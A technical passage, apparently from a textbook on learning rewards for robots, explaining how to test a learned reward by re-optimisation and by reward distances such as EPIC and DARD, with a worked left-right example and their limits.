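The most direct test of a learned reward is to optimise against it under conditions not used in learning. Researchers freeze the reward, change the scene or the robot, and plan or train from scratch with the controller that the robot will use. They should not reuse the policy learned alongside the reward, since the PR2's original pouring policy did far better than a new one trained on the finished cost. They also need a measure of success other than the learned reward, such as whether the almonds land in the cup.

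If the robot fails, the cause could be the reward or the planner. One check is to run the same planner with a reward known to be good. Another is to record a person doing the task well in the new scene, then compute the learned reward for the person's motion and the robot's. If the robot's failed motion gets a higher reward, the learned reward is wrong. If it gets a lower reward, the planner missed a better motion.

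Re-optimisation tests a learned reward only under the changes that the researchers try. A weak optimiser can also make a bad reward look good, because it may miss motions that wrongly receive a high reward. A more thorough search might find them later.

Reward distances compare a learned reward with a reference reward without any planning. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work because a harmless potential can make the difference arbitrarily large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour choose the potential that brings the two rewards closest together and measure the remaining difference. They prove that the square of this distance bounds the loss from above and below, up to constants. Because the distance depends on the dynamics, it is 0 for the original robot and 5 for the rewired one in the left-right example with the potential at B.

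EPIC, short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison, doesn't need the dynamics. It first converts each reward to a standard form,

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + E\left[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\right],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are random states and actions from fixed distributions. Any potential cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for rewards that differ only by a potential and a positive scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

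The random states include moves that no robot can make, such as an arm jumping across the room in one step. A learned network's output for such moves is arbitrary. The dynamics-aware variant, DARD, uses a model of the robot to draw only reachable next states:

$$C_T(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + E\left[\gamma r(s',A,S'') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S',A,S'')\right],$$

where $S'$ follows from $s$ and $S''$ from $s'$. In the left-right example, with each robot's four possible moves weighted equally, the distances between the true and the learned reward are:

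| Distance | Original robot | Rewired robot |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| DARD | 0 | 1 |

EPIC gives a warning even for the original robot, where the learned reward works perfectly. DARD distinguishes the original robot from the rewired one, but only if the researchers have a model of the rewired robot. If they have only the original robot's model, DARD gives no warning.

Both distances average over many transitions, so they can be small despite a rare but serious error. Suppose two converted rewards agree except on one transition in a thousand, where the learned one is too high by ten standard deviations. Their correlation is still 0.95 and their distance only 0.15, but a good planner may steer the robot to that transition.

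Both also need a reference reward, which is missing when people demonstrate a task on a real robot. Researchers can instead learn a reward from each half of the demonstrations and compare the two. A large distance shows that the data don't determine the reward, but two wrong rewards can still be close if they share the same error.
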